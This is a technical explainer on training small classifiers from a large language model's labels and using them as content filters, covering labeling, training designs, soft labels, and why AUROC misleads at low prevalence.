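# Training a small classifier on a large model's judgments and using it as a filter: when the filter can be trusted

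## What is a distilled filter?

A distilled filter is a small, cheap classifier trained to reproduce a large language model's yes-or-no judgments. The usual setting is a big collection, such as web pages, scanned records or messages to a chatbot, that contains some unwanted material. The large model can identify the unwanted items reasonably well, but running it on the whole collection would cost too much. Instead, the large model labels a sample, the small classifier is trained on those labels, and the classifier then filters the rest.

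The large model is the *teacher* and the small one is the *student*. The teacher's answer on one item is its *verdict*. The student's output is a *score*, usually a number between 0 and 1. An item that scores above a chosen *cut-off* gets a *flag*, which marks it for removal, and every other item *passes*. The truth is whether the item should be removed. The teacher can get this wrong, and the student can copy the mistake or make a new one. The closest available approximation to the truth is a set of *gold labels*, which are careful judgments by people, often experts, on a sample small enough for them to read.

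### Why the large model cannot judge everything

The main obstacle to labeling everything with the large model is money. In *LittleLearner*, Li, Zeller and colleagues (2026) wanted to pick the elementary-school material out of FineWeb-Edu, a large public collection of educational web pages. They estimated that labeling the whole collection with Google's Gemini Flash model would cost about $46 million. For *CHSM8* (2026), a chess model that follows instructions about playing style, the obstacle was machine time. The teacher would have needed about 830 node-hours (a node is a machine with four graphics processors) to label the remaining 22.3 million game records. A student with a billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, labeled them in about 14. The student also reproduced the teacher's mistakes. A check contradicted 4.7% of the teacher's labels and 4.5% of the student's.

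Delay matters too, especially when someone is waiting for the answer. In *Do Encoders Suffice?*, Jeon, Medler and colleagues (2026) ran two safety classifiers on the same machine. Llama Guard 4, a 12-billion-parameter model that writes out its answer as text, processed about 1.3 conversations a second, with a median response time of more than 700 milliseconds. A student with 150 million parameters processed about 245 a second, with a median response time under 4 milliseconds.

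Valdes Gonzalez (2026), in *Cost-Aware Model Selection for Text Classification*, calculated the cost of a million requests on several standard tasks. Classifying film reviews as positive or negative cost between $12 and $33 with small models, compared with $843 for GPT-4o and $1,175 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, each given only an instruction. Nearly all of GPT-4o's cost came from reading the reviews, since its answer was a single word. The small models were trained on the benchmark's own labels, not a large model's judgments, so these figures are evidence only about running costs. The speed advantage of small models depends on hardware. On two ordinary processor cores, one of them took a median of 622 milliseconds per review, while GPT-4o answered over the internet in 345.

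At those prices, a team that can wait could pay to have the large model judge a million short texts. The case for training a student becomes very strong when there are hundreds of millions of documents, when the documents are long, or when new ones keep arriving.

### Sample, label, train, choose a cut-off, apply

The student is typically an *encoder*, a neural network that processes a whole text in one pass, using the words on both sides of each word as context, and turns the text into a list of numbers. A small final layer turns that list into the score. BERT is the best-known family of encoders, and ModernBERT (2024) is a widely used successor. A chatbot's model instead works from left to right and produces its answer piece by piece, which is necessary for writing text but not for sorting it.

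Andrews (2026), in *Teaching a small classifier to spend expensive attention wisely*, describes a complete case from start to finish. The collection was about 2.8 million pages of California police records, and the aim was to find the notices that tell an officer that he or she is under investigation. (The "positive" page here is one to find. In a filter it is one to remove, but the machinery is the same.)

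Notices are rare, so when choosing pages to label, the team drew more heavily from those with telltale features, such as the word "complaint" or a memo header. GPT-4o-mini proposed a label for each page, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the label against an image of the page. If a person had also read the page, the team used that person's label. This gave 1,648 labeled pages, 291 of them notices. The team trained a student on them, chose a cut-off to suit whoever would receive the selected pages, and ran the student on the whole collection. To test the student, they trained a version without the 462 pages that people had checked and scored it on those pages.

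Andrews's student was a logistic regression, in essence a weighted sum of word counts, and fits in one megabyte. A small encoder trained on the same pages found about the same share of notices on average but gave less stable results, which Andrews attributes to having too few examples. Projects that use encoders tend to collect many more judgments from the large model. For *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024), Llama 3 scored 460,000 web pages, and a student trained on those scores then processed 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 6,000 GPU hours.

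Collecting verdicts on that scale is feasible. The teacher in *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) labeled about 97,000 prompts in 7.9 hours. The project did not use the teacher for its gold labels, because a test set labeled by the teacher would have measured agreement with the teacher instead of correctness.

### Where the idea comes from

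Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) gave distillation its name in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*. The most accurate systems of the time often averaged the outputs of many networks, which made them too slow to offer to large numbers of users. They instead trained one small network to imitate the combined system's output. They credited Rich Caruana and collaborators with an earlier version, and *Distilling Model Knowledge* (2015) lists several older names for related ideas, including "model compression".

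"Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network" trains a small network to match a large network's full set of probabilities, which carries more information than its top answer. For example, the large network might give a picture of a BMW a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but a far smaller one of being a carrot, and the small network can learn from that difference. A probability used as a training target in this way is a *soft label*. On handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A small network made 146 when trained in the ordinary way, and 74 when it also had to match the large network's soft labels.

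They then removed every 3 from the student's training material. The student got 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test wrong, but only 14 after they raised its output for "3" by a fixed amount. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the large model's probabilities for images of other digits, but its threshold for answering "3" was too high. A filter can likewise produce good scores and have a bad cut-off.

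A few years later, researchers began using language models as teachers. In *Want To Reduce Labeling Cost?* (2021), Wang, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 label texts and trained smaller models, including the encoder RoBERTa, on those labels. A label for a short film-review sentence cost as little as $0.002 from GPT-3 and $0.11 from a crowd worker. On that task, a student trained on $1.10 worth of GPT-3 labels performed as well as one trained on $27.50 worth of human labels, though human labels gave better results when the budget was large. *Is GPT-3 a Good Data Annotator?* (2022) describes the practice as distilling GPT-3's knowledge into small networks.

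Hinton and his colleagues had the correct answers for their training data, and they found that training the student on these along with the soft labels helped. People who use a language model for labels mostly do so because they have few correct answers or none. They give the model the question in words, it often returns only a yes or no, and nothing in the training procedure corrects the student where that answer is wrong.

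### Two positions for a cheap classifier

A student can make the final decision after a coarse first stage, or it can select which items a stronger judge evaluates.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) uses the student as the last stage of a pipeline meant to keep knowledge related to biological weapons out of a language model's training data. The first stage is a list of keywords. About nine documents in ten contain fewer than two of them and stay in the data with no further check. The others go to a ModernBERT classifier, which removes those that score above its cut-off. The classifier is there to keep the harmless documents that a keyword list inevitably catches. (Its training labels came partly from experts, so it is only partly a distilled filter.) A classifier in this position is a *second-stage filter*.

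In the other arrangement, the student *escalates* some items to a more expensive judge and decides the rest itself. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) says the company does this in areas such as biology and self-harm. Small, fast classifiers pick out the relevant content, and a slower model that reasons about a written policy reviews it. *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (Kim, Catheland and Ailamaki, 2026) studies a version for databases in which the large model reads only the documents the student is unsure about. The paper treats the large model's answer as the truth, so a 90% accuracy target in its setup means 90% agreement with the large model.

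An error does more harm when the student makes the final decision. A false flag then deletes an acceptable document, a miss leaves an unwanted one in place, and no later step can correct either error. If a stronger judge reviews the documents the student flags, a false flag adds one extra call, which costs roughly a tenth of a cent at the film-review prices, and the judge can reverse the flag.

Escalation doesn't help with misses, though, because an item that the student does not escalate gets no second look. This is presumably why OpenAI uses classifiers that catch nearly everything relevant, even though they raise more false alarms. In Andrews's police records, about 91% of the 2.8 million pages scored below 0.1. Andrews suggests that a pipeline could reject these pages automatically, since no notice in the gold set scored that low. But the gold set had 462 pages, and the rejected pile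 would have about 2.6 million. If one page in a thousand in that pile were a notice, the pipeline would lose 2,600 notices, and a check on 462 pages would very likely have missed the problem.

### Four counts and a running example

Once the cut-off is fixed, every item that reaches the filter falls into one of four cells.

| | Flagged | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| **Should be removed** | true positives (TP) | false negatives (FN), the misses |
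| **Acceptable** | false positives (FP), the false alarms | true negatives (TN) |

*Recall*, also called the true positive rate, is the share of items needing removal that the filter flags, TP / (TP + FN). The *false positive rate* is the share of acceptable items that it flags, FP / (FP + TN). *Precision* is the share of flagged items that should be removed, TP / (TP + FP). *Prevalence* is the share of all items that should be removed, (TP + FN) / (TP + FP + TN + FN).

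Recall and the false positive rate are each calculated from one row of the table. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with prevalence even when recall and the false positive rate stay the same. Raising the cut-off usually increases precision but lowers recall. When Andrews raised it from about 0.42 to 0.63, precision rose from 69% to 88% and recall fell from 95% to 81%.

Two common measures describe the scores across all cut-offs. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen item that should be removed scores higher than a randomly chosen acceptable one. AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall as the cut-off moves. *Calibration* is the match between scores and frequencies. In a calibrated filter, 80% of the items that score 0.8 really should be removed.

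For example, a collection might have 1,000,000 documents, of which 10,000 should be removed, a prevalence of 1%. A first stage passes 50,000 documents to the filter, including 9,500 of those 10,000, so the prevalence among the documents that reach the filter is 19%. At its cut-off, the filter has a recall of 90%.

- It catches 8,550 documents (90% of 9,500).
- It misses 950 that it had in front of it.
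- Another 500 never reached it, because the first stage let them through.

So 1,450 unwanted documents remain, and the pipeline's overall recall is 85.5% (95% times 90%). The filter also receives 40,500 acceptable documents, and its precision depends on how many of them it flags.

Even a perfect student would leave the 500 in place. A test on documents drawn from the 50,000 would show 90% recall and would not reveal the 500. To find them, someone would have to search the 950,000 documents that the first stage let through, where they make up one in 1,900.

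## How is a small classifier trained on a large model's verdicts?

The first step is to write the question that the large model will answer about each item. The small classifier is trained only on the items and the large model's verdicts, so vague wording in the question affects it only through inconsistent verdicts.

### The judging prompt

The prompt can be very short. In *System1-Arena* (2026), a benchmark of questions with fixed answers, the prompt describes the model as a classifier, gives the input and one question, and ends with "Reply yes or no."

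The hard part of writing the question for the teacher is defining its terms. "Does this document give dangerous advice?" leaves open whether a news report about dangerous advice counts, and the teacher may treat such cases differently from one document to the next. A practical way to find these gaps is to run the prompt on a hundred or so items with gold labels and read the disagreements. Once the question has been rewritten to fix them, those items can't be used as a test, because the new wording was fitted to them.

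Developers can use the same comparison to choose the teacher model. In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, da Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) tested several candidates against gold labels before choosing Llama Guard 3 8B, a safety classifier from Meta. It had the lowest false-alarm rate on harmless prompts (6.8%) and the highest average F1 over seven categories of harm. F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), calculated at one cut-off. A smaller version of the same model almost never used the self-harm and private-information categories, so a student trained on its labels would have seen few examples of either.

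The winner's F1 was still only 0.517. Every model, large or small, did poorly on some categories, such as harmful advice, and the paper attributes this to how the categories were defined. If that is right, a bigger student would not have helped.

### Which items to label

The training documents should be sampled from those the first stage passes on. In the running example, the first stage passes on 50,000 of a million documents, and 19% of those should be removed. A random sample of 2,000 from the whole million would include about 100 of these 50,000 documents, and about 19 of the 100 would be positives. A random sample of 2,000 from the 50,000 would include about 380 positives.

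The acceptable documents also differ in kind. Suppose the first stage is a list of keywords about poisons. In the whole collection, most acceptable documents are things such as recipes and football reports, which a student can separate from the positives by vocabulary. Among the 50,000, the acceptable documents are toxicology lectures and crime novels, which contain the same keywords as the positives. A student trained on the whole collection would mostly learn to make the same distinction as the keyword list, which is of no use once the list has run.

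Kim and colleagues follow the same rule for the sample they use to set their cut-off. An earlier step had already collected some verdicts, but it had concentrated on groups of documents that were hard to sort. They therefore collected verdicts on a new sample from the remaining pool instead of reusing the earlier ones.

A random sample contains enough positives when they make up 19% of the items, but not when they make up 1% or less. In that case, teams add likely positives to the sample, as Andrews did for the police records. *100x Cost & Latency Reduction* (Chung, Desai and colleagues, 2026) lists remedies that work on items already labeled: discarding some negatives, repeating some positives, or giving errors on positives more weight during training.

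da Cruz Filho and colleagues took the last of these routes. They weighted the positives in each category by the square root of the ratio of negatives to positives, up to a limit of 12. With 64 negatives per positive, the weight is 8. When they removed the weights from a small test network, the share of harmful prompts it caught fell from 49% to 26%, and its false alarms on harmless prompts fell from 17% to 9%. No other ingredient they tested made a clear difference.

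It's less clear what the weights improved. Take a group of similar items of which a share *p* is positive. With a weight of *w* on the positives, the score that minimizes the training loss is no longer *p* but

*wp* / (*wp* + 1 − *p*).

For *w* = 8 and *p* = 1/9, this comes to 0.5. So the weight has much the same effect as lowering the cut-off on the unweighted scores from 0.5 to 1/9. The cut-off stayed at 0.5 throughout the experiment, and a lower one might have recovered much of the lost recall without any weights.

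Enriching the training set with positives shifts scores by the same formula, where *w* is the factor by which the sample over-represents positives. A team can enrich the training set freely, but it should measure precision on a sample with the natural rate of positives, or correct for the enrichment.

### Verdicts or probabilities

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. To get a soft label, one looks at the position where the answer starts and reads off the probabilities of "yes" and "no". They rarely add up to 1, since other tokens get a share too, so one rescales them:

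*p* = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

If "yes" has probability 0.57 and "no" has 0.38, the soft label is 0.57 / (0.57 + 0.38) = 0.6. *MoVa* (2025), which classifies texts by the moral values they express, looked for the opposite answer among the 20 most likely tokens and set the probability of the chosen answer to 1 if the opposite was missing. If the teacher reasons before it answers, the probabilities are read after the reasoning. The answer is often settled by then, so the probability may be close to 0 or 1 even for a difficult item.

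*Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) recommends storing the large model's full probabilities, because nobody can recover them later from a yes or no. It also warns against reading them as true uncertainty. A soft label of 0.6 doesn't mean that 60% of such items are positive.

Another way to find doubtful items is to compare several teachers' verdicts. Jeon and colleagues took the majority vote of seven automated judges on whether a chatbot's response was harmful. Agreement was low, with a kappa of 0.23, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. To exclude contested items, they made a second training set that kept a response only if no judge or at least five judges labeled it harmful. This removed 45% of the data.

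On test items chosen for agreement between judges, the larger of the two students had an F1 of 0.90 and an AUPRC of 0.92 when trained without the contested items, compared with 0.85 and 0.96 when trained on everything. Dropping those items seems to have improved F1 at the chosen cut-off but worsened the ranking. The comparison doesn't measure performance on contested items, where one would expect most of a filter's errors.

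### Splitting and checking

The team divides the labeled items into a training set, a validation set (used to decide when to stop training and where to set the cut-off) and a test set. A random split can make the test score misleading when some items are closely related. In Jeon and colleagues' data, 16 chatbots had answered each question, so a random split would have put answers to the same question in both the training and test sets. The student could then have scored well by recognizing the question. Jeon and colleagues kept all rows with the same question in the same set. In a collection of web pages, the related items would be copies, pages built from one template, and successive versions of a document.

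da Cruz Filho and colleagues searched for exact duplicates after normalizing the text, and deleted the training copy whenever a prompt also appeared in the test data. Stekel (2026), in *Joint or Per-Option?*, went further and dropped training items that shared a passage of 120 characters or more with a public test item. Even so, Stekel's own development sets, which came from the same pool as the training data, overestimated every model's score on private tests run by someone else. A careful split removes leaks, but it still only measures performance on more of the same material.

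After training, the easiest check is fidelity, since the teacher's verdicts on the held-out items already exist. Chung and colleagues automated this step in Google's database products. Their system uses the student only if its accuracy against the large model's labels is close enough to the large model's performance, and otherwise sends every row to the large model. This check can catch a student that has failed to learn, but not errors in the teacher's verdicts.

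### Four designs for the student

| Design | How it produces a score | What training changes |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen encoder with a small head | An existing encoder turns the document into a vector (a list of numbers), and a small classifier scores the vector | Only the small classifier |
| Fully tuned encoder | The encoder reads the document and a final layer scores it | The whole network |
| Bi-encoder | One vector for the question, one for the document; the score is their similarity | The encoder, or a layer on top of it |
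| Cross-encoder | The encoder reads question and document together | Usually the whole network |

The frozen design needs very few labels. Chung and colleagues trained a logistic regression with nearly default settings on 200 emails that Gemini 2.5 had labeled as spam or not. The classifier was right on 98% of the test emails, and Gemini was right on 96%. Spam is an easy case, and a later section examines whether a small classifier can really be more accurate than the model that labeled its training data. On a table of 10 million product reviews, the same approach was 329 times faster and 728 times cheaper than running the large model on every row. The document vectors can be reused, so a new question needs only another small batch of labels.

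Tuning the whole encoder takes more examples, as Andrews found with 1,648 pages, but the encoder can then learn to keep the distinctions that matter for this question.

Bi-encoders and cross-encoders come from search, where the question keeps changing and has to be part of the input. Agrawal, Ahemad and Sembium (2025), in *Rationale-Guided Distillation for E-Commerce Relevance Classification*, used explanations written by large models to help train a 110-million-parameter cross-encoder to judge whether a product fits a shopper's query. Its AUROC was within 1% of that of 7-billion-parameter models, and it was 50 times faster. A filter with one fixed question doesn't need the question as input, because training builds it into the weights. A fully tuned encoder therefore has the main advantage of a cross-encoder, because it in effect processes the whole document together with the question before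 compressing anything.

### How one word gets lost

Two medical notes might be identical except that one reads "a history of seizures" and the other "no history of seizures". The answers to "Has the patient had seizures?" are then opposite. A bi-encoder compresses each note into one vector before taking the question into account. General-purpose encoders mostly learn to place texts on the same topic close together, so the notes' vectors, *a* and *b*, are nearly identical.

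The usual similarity score is the cosine, which for vectors of length 1 is the dot product with the question's vector *q*. For any such *q*,

|*q*·*a* − *q*·*b*| ≤ ‖*a* − *b*‖.

The two scores can't differ by more than the distance between the two notes' embeddings. If that distance is tiny, no phrasing of the question will separate them, and larger differences from length, style and subject will obscure the small gap. A cross-encoder processes "no", "seizures" and the question together, so the negation can affect the result before the text is compressed.

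NevIR, a search benchmark, consists of document pairs that differ only in a negation, with one query for each document. A system gets credit for a pair only if it ranks the two documents correctly for both queries, so guessing yields 25%, and most systems in the original study did no better. *Reproducing NevIR* (van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues, 2025) repeated the test with newer systems and found that bi-encoders had improved. But only cross-encoders and large language models that reorder a whole list of results did reasonably well on both NevIR and a second benchmark about exclusions.

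The problem persists in recent models. *Coverage Under Contradiction* (2026) compared the scores of documents with those of copies edited to reverse their meaning. When the edit was very small, BM25, a decades-old formula based on matching words, ranked the original higher in 83% of pairs. Two current embedding models, from Qwen and Jina, did so in roughly half.

These tests used search models without further training, and a student trained on verdicts is more likely to succeed. A small classifier on top of a frozen encoder can in principle magnify a small difference between vectors, but it has to learn that difference from its training examples, and it can't recover information that the vectors don't contain. A frozen encoder is therefore a reasonable choice for judging what a document is about, but a riskier one for judging what the document says about its topic.

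When Kim and colleagues replaced their own design with a bi-encoder in their escalation system, the average time per query rose from 329 to 415 seconds, and the number of queries that met the 90% accuracy target fell from 16 of 17 to 13. Their design has two parts. The first is a small network that takes the question's and the document's vectors together, which they call a cross-encoder although the vectors come from a frozen encoder. The second keeps a separate vector for every token and is presumably the part that preserves negations. The experiment can't confirm that because it replaced both parts at once.

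### Hard and soft labels

Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how far its scores are from the targets. The standard choice for yes-or-no tasks is binary cross-entropy. For an item with target *t* and score *s*, it is

L = −*t* log *s* − (1 − *t*) log(1 − *s*).

With hard labels, *t* is 1 for a "yes" and 0 for a "no". With soft labels, *t* is the teacher's probability of "yes". If that probability is 0.6, the hard label is "yes", and the two losses (with natural logarithms) compare as follows.

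| Student's score | Loss with hard label 1 | Loss with soft label 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.6 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.98 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 1.85 |

With a hard label of 1, the loss keeps falling as the student's score approaches 1, while with a soft label of 0.6 it is lowest at a score of 0.6. The gradient of the loss with respect to the student's raw output, before it is converted to a score between 0 and 1, is proportional to *s* − *t*, where *s* is the score and *t* is the label. Training moves the output in the direction opposite to the gradient. At a score of 0.9, the hard label therefore raises the score (0.9 − 1 = −0.1), while the soft label lowers it with a gradient three times as large (0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3).

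Sampling the teacher's verdict many times and training on all of the answers would have the same effect as training on a soft label. If the soft label were 60% "yes", about 60% of the sampled answers would be "yes", and their average loss would match the soft-label loss. The soft label gives that average in a single call. It carries less information than the soft labels of Hinton and colleagues, because with only two possible answers it is a single number that shows how sure the teacher is.

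When Kim and colleagues trained the main parts of their student on hard labels instead of soft ones, the average time per query rose from 328.7 to 355.8 seconds, about 8%, and only 12 of the 17 queries met the accuracy target instead of 16. They explain that the hard-label student became overconfident near the boundary, so it classified documents itself that it should have escalated. However, this setting favors soft labels, because the target is agreement with the teacher and the system depends on the student being unsure where the teacher is unsure.

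In *HarmAug*, by contrast, Lee, Seong and colleagues (2024) distilled a safety classifier using several degrees of softening for the teacher's output and got the best average AUPRC with hard labels. They tested against the benchmarks' own labels, and AUPRC depends only on the order of the scores, so matching the teacher's uncertainty did not in itself improve a student's result. Their student also learned from a second set of labels, which may have supplied some of what soft labels would have added.

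*Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) suggests that soft labels can also delay overfitting. On three datasets, students trained on soft labels kept improving after those trained on hard labels had begun to overfit, and they ended with similar or better accuracy. Those soft labels recorded disagreement between people, which is probably better information than one model's token probabilities. So far, soft labels look most useful when the score itself will guide a decision, such as whether to escalate. Anyone who has stored the probabilities can train both versions and compare them on gold labels.

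### HarmAug and the size of the student

HarmAug is an early, well-documented case of a student outperforming its teacher on average. The teacher was Llama Guard 3, with 8 billion parameters, and the student was DeBERTa, an encoder with 435 million. The student was trained on WildGuardMix, a public set of prompts and responses labeled for harmfulness, plus extra items that the team generated and the teacher labeled. The table gives averages over four benchmarks.

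| Model | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.708 | 0.772 |
| Student without the extra items | 0.727 | 0.796 |
| Student with the extra items | 0.736 | 0.836 |

The student also learned from the dataset's own labels, which could correct the teacher's mistakes, so distillation alone can't explain its lead. The loss gave equal weight to the teacher's output and the dataset's label. Because cross-entropy is linear in the target, this is the same as training on the average of the two. If the teacher's label was "harmful" and the dataset's was "harmless", the target was 0.5.

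The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. Nearly all of the student's lead in AUPRC comes from ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, where the student scored 0.755 and the teacher 0.482. On the other three benchmarks, their scores were within 0.02 of each other. The student and teacher each had the higher F1 on two benchmarks, and one of the student's two was the test portion of WildGuardMix, the dataset that supplied its training labels.

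Lee and colleagues also trained smaller versions of DeBERTa on the same data, including the extra items.

| Parameters | F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 0.644 | 0.759 |
| 142 million | 0.678 | 0.795 |
| 184 million | 0.709 | 0.809 |
| 435 million | 0.736 | 0.836 |

Size helped at every step, but the choice of model mattered about as much. The 184-million-parameter DeBERTa did better than a 335-million-parameter BERT (0.686 and 0.784). A 494-million-parameter Qwen2, which reads text left to right as chatbots do, had the lowest AUPRC of all the students, 0.706.

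Later comparisons are less clear. Jeon and colleagues trained encoders with 150 and 400 million parameters. On their full test set, the larger encoder found 85% of the harmful responses and the smaller one found 58%, but the larger one had lower precision (30% against 52%) and a slightly lower AUROC (0.929 against 0.939). These differences look more like the effect of a different cut-off than of a better classifier. The comparison is also weak evidence either way, because the test labels describe the prompts, while the students judged the responses.

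In da Cruz Filho and colleagues' experiments, size mattered mainly for harmless prompts that look harmful. Encoders with 22 and 66 million parameters both had an F1 of about 0.50 on the main test, but the smaller one raised false alarms on 21% of the harmless prompts and the larger one on 10%. A generative student with 500 million parameters raised false alarms on 3.8%, slightly less than the teacher's 4.8%, but it also caught slightly fewer harmful prompts (71% against 74%). A simple model based on word counts had the students' best F1 on the main test, 0.53, but raised false alarms on 25% of the harmless prompts. The main test contained no harmless prompts, so reacting to alarming words could not lower a student's score on it.

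### Small models in 2026

Small classifiers are now a standard part of safety systems. *GLiNER Guard* (2026) describes compact encoders as a practical middle tier between narrow classifiers and large models that write out their verdicts. On an ordinary desktop processor, da Cruz Filho and colleagues' smaller encoder takes about 8 milliseconds per request and their larger one about 24.

Some recent encoders accept the question as part of the input, which might make a separate student unnecessary. Stekel trained six of them, with 17 million to 1 billion parameters, for about $80 of rented computing time in total. Across 209 tasks, the versions with 68 and 150 million parameters were 5 to 6 percentage points more accurate than a 435-million-parameter DeBERTa that also takes the question as input. On the 145 tasks that didn't overlap with their training data, they were at least as accurate as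 the DeBERTa. But all six were overconfident on unfamiliar tasks, and in private tests the three smallest stayed close to the bottom of the scale on new subject areas.

Ready-made safety classifiers have a similar weakness. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) tested six of them, with 86 million to 7 billion parameters, on three sets of attempts to get around a chatbot's safeguards, and concluded that such models are unreliable across tasks without further training.

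## What does AUROC say about a filter, and what does it miss?

A trained student gives every document a score, and the measure papers most often report for those scores is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. AUROC measures how well the scores rank documents, but choosing a filter requires more information. The examples below assume gold labels.

### A curve from nine documents

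Suppose a student scores nine documents, four of which should be removed.

| Score | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | remove | remove | keep | remove | keep | keep | remove | keep | keep |

With a cut-off above 0.95, the student flags nothing, so recall and the false positive rate are both 0. As the cut-off drops past one document at a time, each document that should be removed raises recall by 1/4, and each acceptable one raises the false positive rate by 1/5. Plotting recall on the vertical axis and the false positive rate on the horizontal axis gives a staircase from the bottom left corner to the top right, which is the ROC curve.

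Each step to the right adds a column of width 1/5 to the area under the curve. Its height is the recall, the share of positives that score higher than the acceptable document just passed. The five heights are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75, 1 and 1, so the total area is 0.8.

Adding up the columns amounts to counting the pairs in which a positive scores higher than an acceptable document, which is 16 of the 20 possible pairs. AUROC therefore equals the probability that a random positive scores higher than a random acceptable document, with a tie counting as half. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

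### What AUROC does not depend on

If we replace each acceptable document with ten copies of itself, the share of positives falls from 44% to 7%, but the ROC curve doesn't change, because ten small steps to the right cover the same distance as one large step did. Precision at a cut-off of 0.5 falls from 60% to 13%, because the student now flags three positives and twenty acceptable documents, where before it flagged three and two.

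AUROC doesn't depend on the choice of cut-off, since the area covers all of them, and only the order of the scores affects it. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the last point with ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant. Its AUROC on 894 women was 0.91. If a hospital divided every estimate by 100, the AUROC would still be 0.91, but no patient would reach the 10% threshold that doctors often use for more extensive surgery.

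Because AUROC does not depend on the cut-off, comparing it with and without the weights that da Cruz Filho and colleagues put on the positives would help show whether the weights improved the ranking or only had the same effect as lowering the cut-off.

### An AUROC of 0.95 when one document in a hundred is unwanted

Suppose the scores of acceptable documents follow a bell curve, and the scores of positives follow a bell curve of the same width, shifted upward by *d* standard deviations. The difference between a random positive's score and a random acceptable document's score then has mean *d* and standard deviation √2, so

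AUROC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below *x*. An AUROC of 0.95 requires *d* = 2.33. A false positive rate of 1% requires a cut-off 2.33 standard deviations above the average acceptable document. The average positive sits at exactly that point, so half of the positives score above the cut-off and half below. An AUROC of 0.95 thus means 50% recall at a 1% false positive rate.

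Precision follows from recall *R*, the false positive rate *F* and prevalence *p*:

precision = *pR* / (*pR* + (1 − *p*)*F*).

*pR* is the share of all documents that the filter flags correctly, and (1 − *p*)*F* is the share it flags by mistake. In a million documents at 1% prevalence, this filter would flag 5,000 of the 10,000 positives and 9,900 of the 990,000 negatives, so its precision would be 34%. *An Insight on Evaluation Metrics Under the Imbalanced Case of Anomaly Detection* (2026) gives the general reason, which is that when negatives are plentiful, even a large number of false positives barely raises the false positive rate.

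The table shows other cut-offs for the same filter.

| False positive rate | Recall | Precision at 1% prevalence | Precision at 19% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 22% | 69% | 98% |
| 1% | 50% | 34% | 92% |
| 5% | 75% | 13% | 78% |
| 14.8% | 90% | 6% | 59% |

Every row has the same AUROC. Whether 0.95 is good enough depends on which row the filter has to operate in.

Ratigan, Heuton and colleagues (2025), in *Partial VOROS*, draw the precision formula as a line on the ROC plot. A filter has a precision of at least *α* only where

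*R* ≥ *α*(1 − *p*) / ((1 − *α*)*p*) × *F*.

If at least half of the flags must be right and prevalence is 1%, recall has to be at least 99 times the false positive rate. Only cut-offs with a false positive rate of 1/99 or less can achieve that, and they occupy about 1% of the horizontal range of the ROC plot. The filter in the example can meet this requirement only with a recall of about 36% or less.

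Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and the results can be worse. *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting* (Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues, 2026) reports on a competition to detect early cancerous changes in images of the esophagus. The organizers measured precision at 90% recall, with 100 normal images for each abnormal one. One team's model had an average AUROC of 0.946 in the team's own cross-validation and 0.771 on the organizers' development set, where its precision was 1.1%, compared with 1.0% for flagging every image.

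### After the first stage

In the running example, the first stage passes on 50,000 of a million documents, and 9,500 of those 50,000 should be removed. Suppose a student has 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate. It would flag 9,000 positives and 49,500 acceptable documents if it were applied to the whole million, a precision of 15%. Its precision would rise to 81% on the 50,000, where it would flag 8,550 positives and 2,025 acceptable documents.

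That improvement comes entirely from prevalence and assumes that the false positive rate stays at 5%. There is little reason to expect that, because the acceptable documents passed on are the hard ones. If the student flags 20% of them, it produces 8,100 false flags and its precision is 51%.

A test on random documents from the collection would barely reveal the problem, because the 40,500 acceptable documents handed on are only 4.1% of all the acceptable documents. If the student flagged 20% of these 40,500 and no other acceptable documents, its false positive rate on random documents would be 0.8%.

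AUROC has the same weakness, since it too averages over acceptable documents. A student that had only learned to copy the keyword list would give a score of 1 to every document the list passes on and 0 to every other document. On random documents, 95% of positives and 4.1% of acceptable documents would get a 1, for an AUROC of 0.95. This matches the AUROC of the filter in the previous example, but the student would add nothing to the pipeline. All 50,000 documents it would receive there would score 1, for an AUROC of 0.5.

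In *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) tested five programs that score stretches of genetic sequence as possible microRNA genes. In the first test, the negatives were real microRNAs with their letters shuffled. In the second, a screening program called RNAz had already selected candidates from a worm's genome, much as a first stage would, and the negatives were the candidates that matched no known microRNA.

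| Program | AUROC, shuffled negatives | AUROC, screened candidates | AUPRC, shuffled negatives | AUPRC, screened candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiRFinder | 0.992 | 0.772 | 0.945 | 0.106 |
| miPred | 0.991 | 0.707 | 0.976 | 0.024 |
| ProMiR | 0.974 | 0.711 | 0.801 | 0.035 |
| RNAfold | 0.964 | 0.706 | 0.670 | 0.015 |
| RNAmicro | 0.858 | 0.886 | 0.559 | 0.054 |

Four of the five programs got much worse. RNAfold calculates how stably a sequence folds. RNAz also uses folding stability, so stability was probably much less useful for telling the candidates apart. A student that relies on the same features as the first stage is likely to get worse in a similar way.

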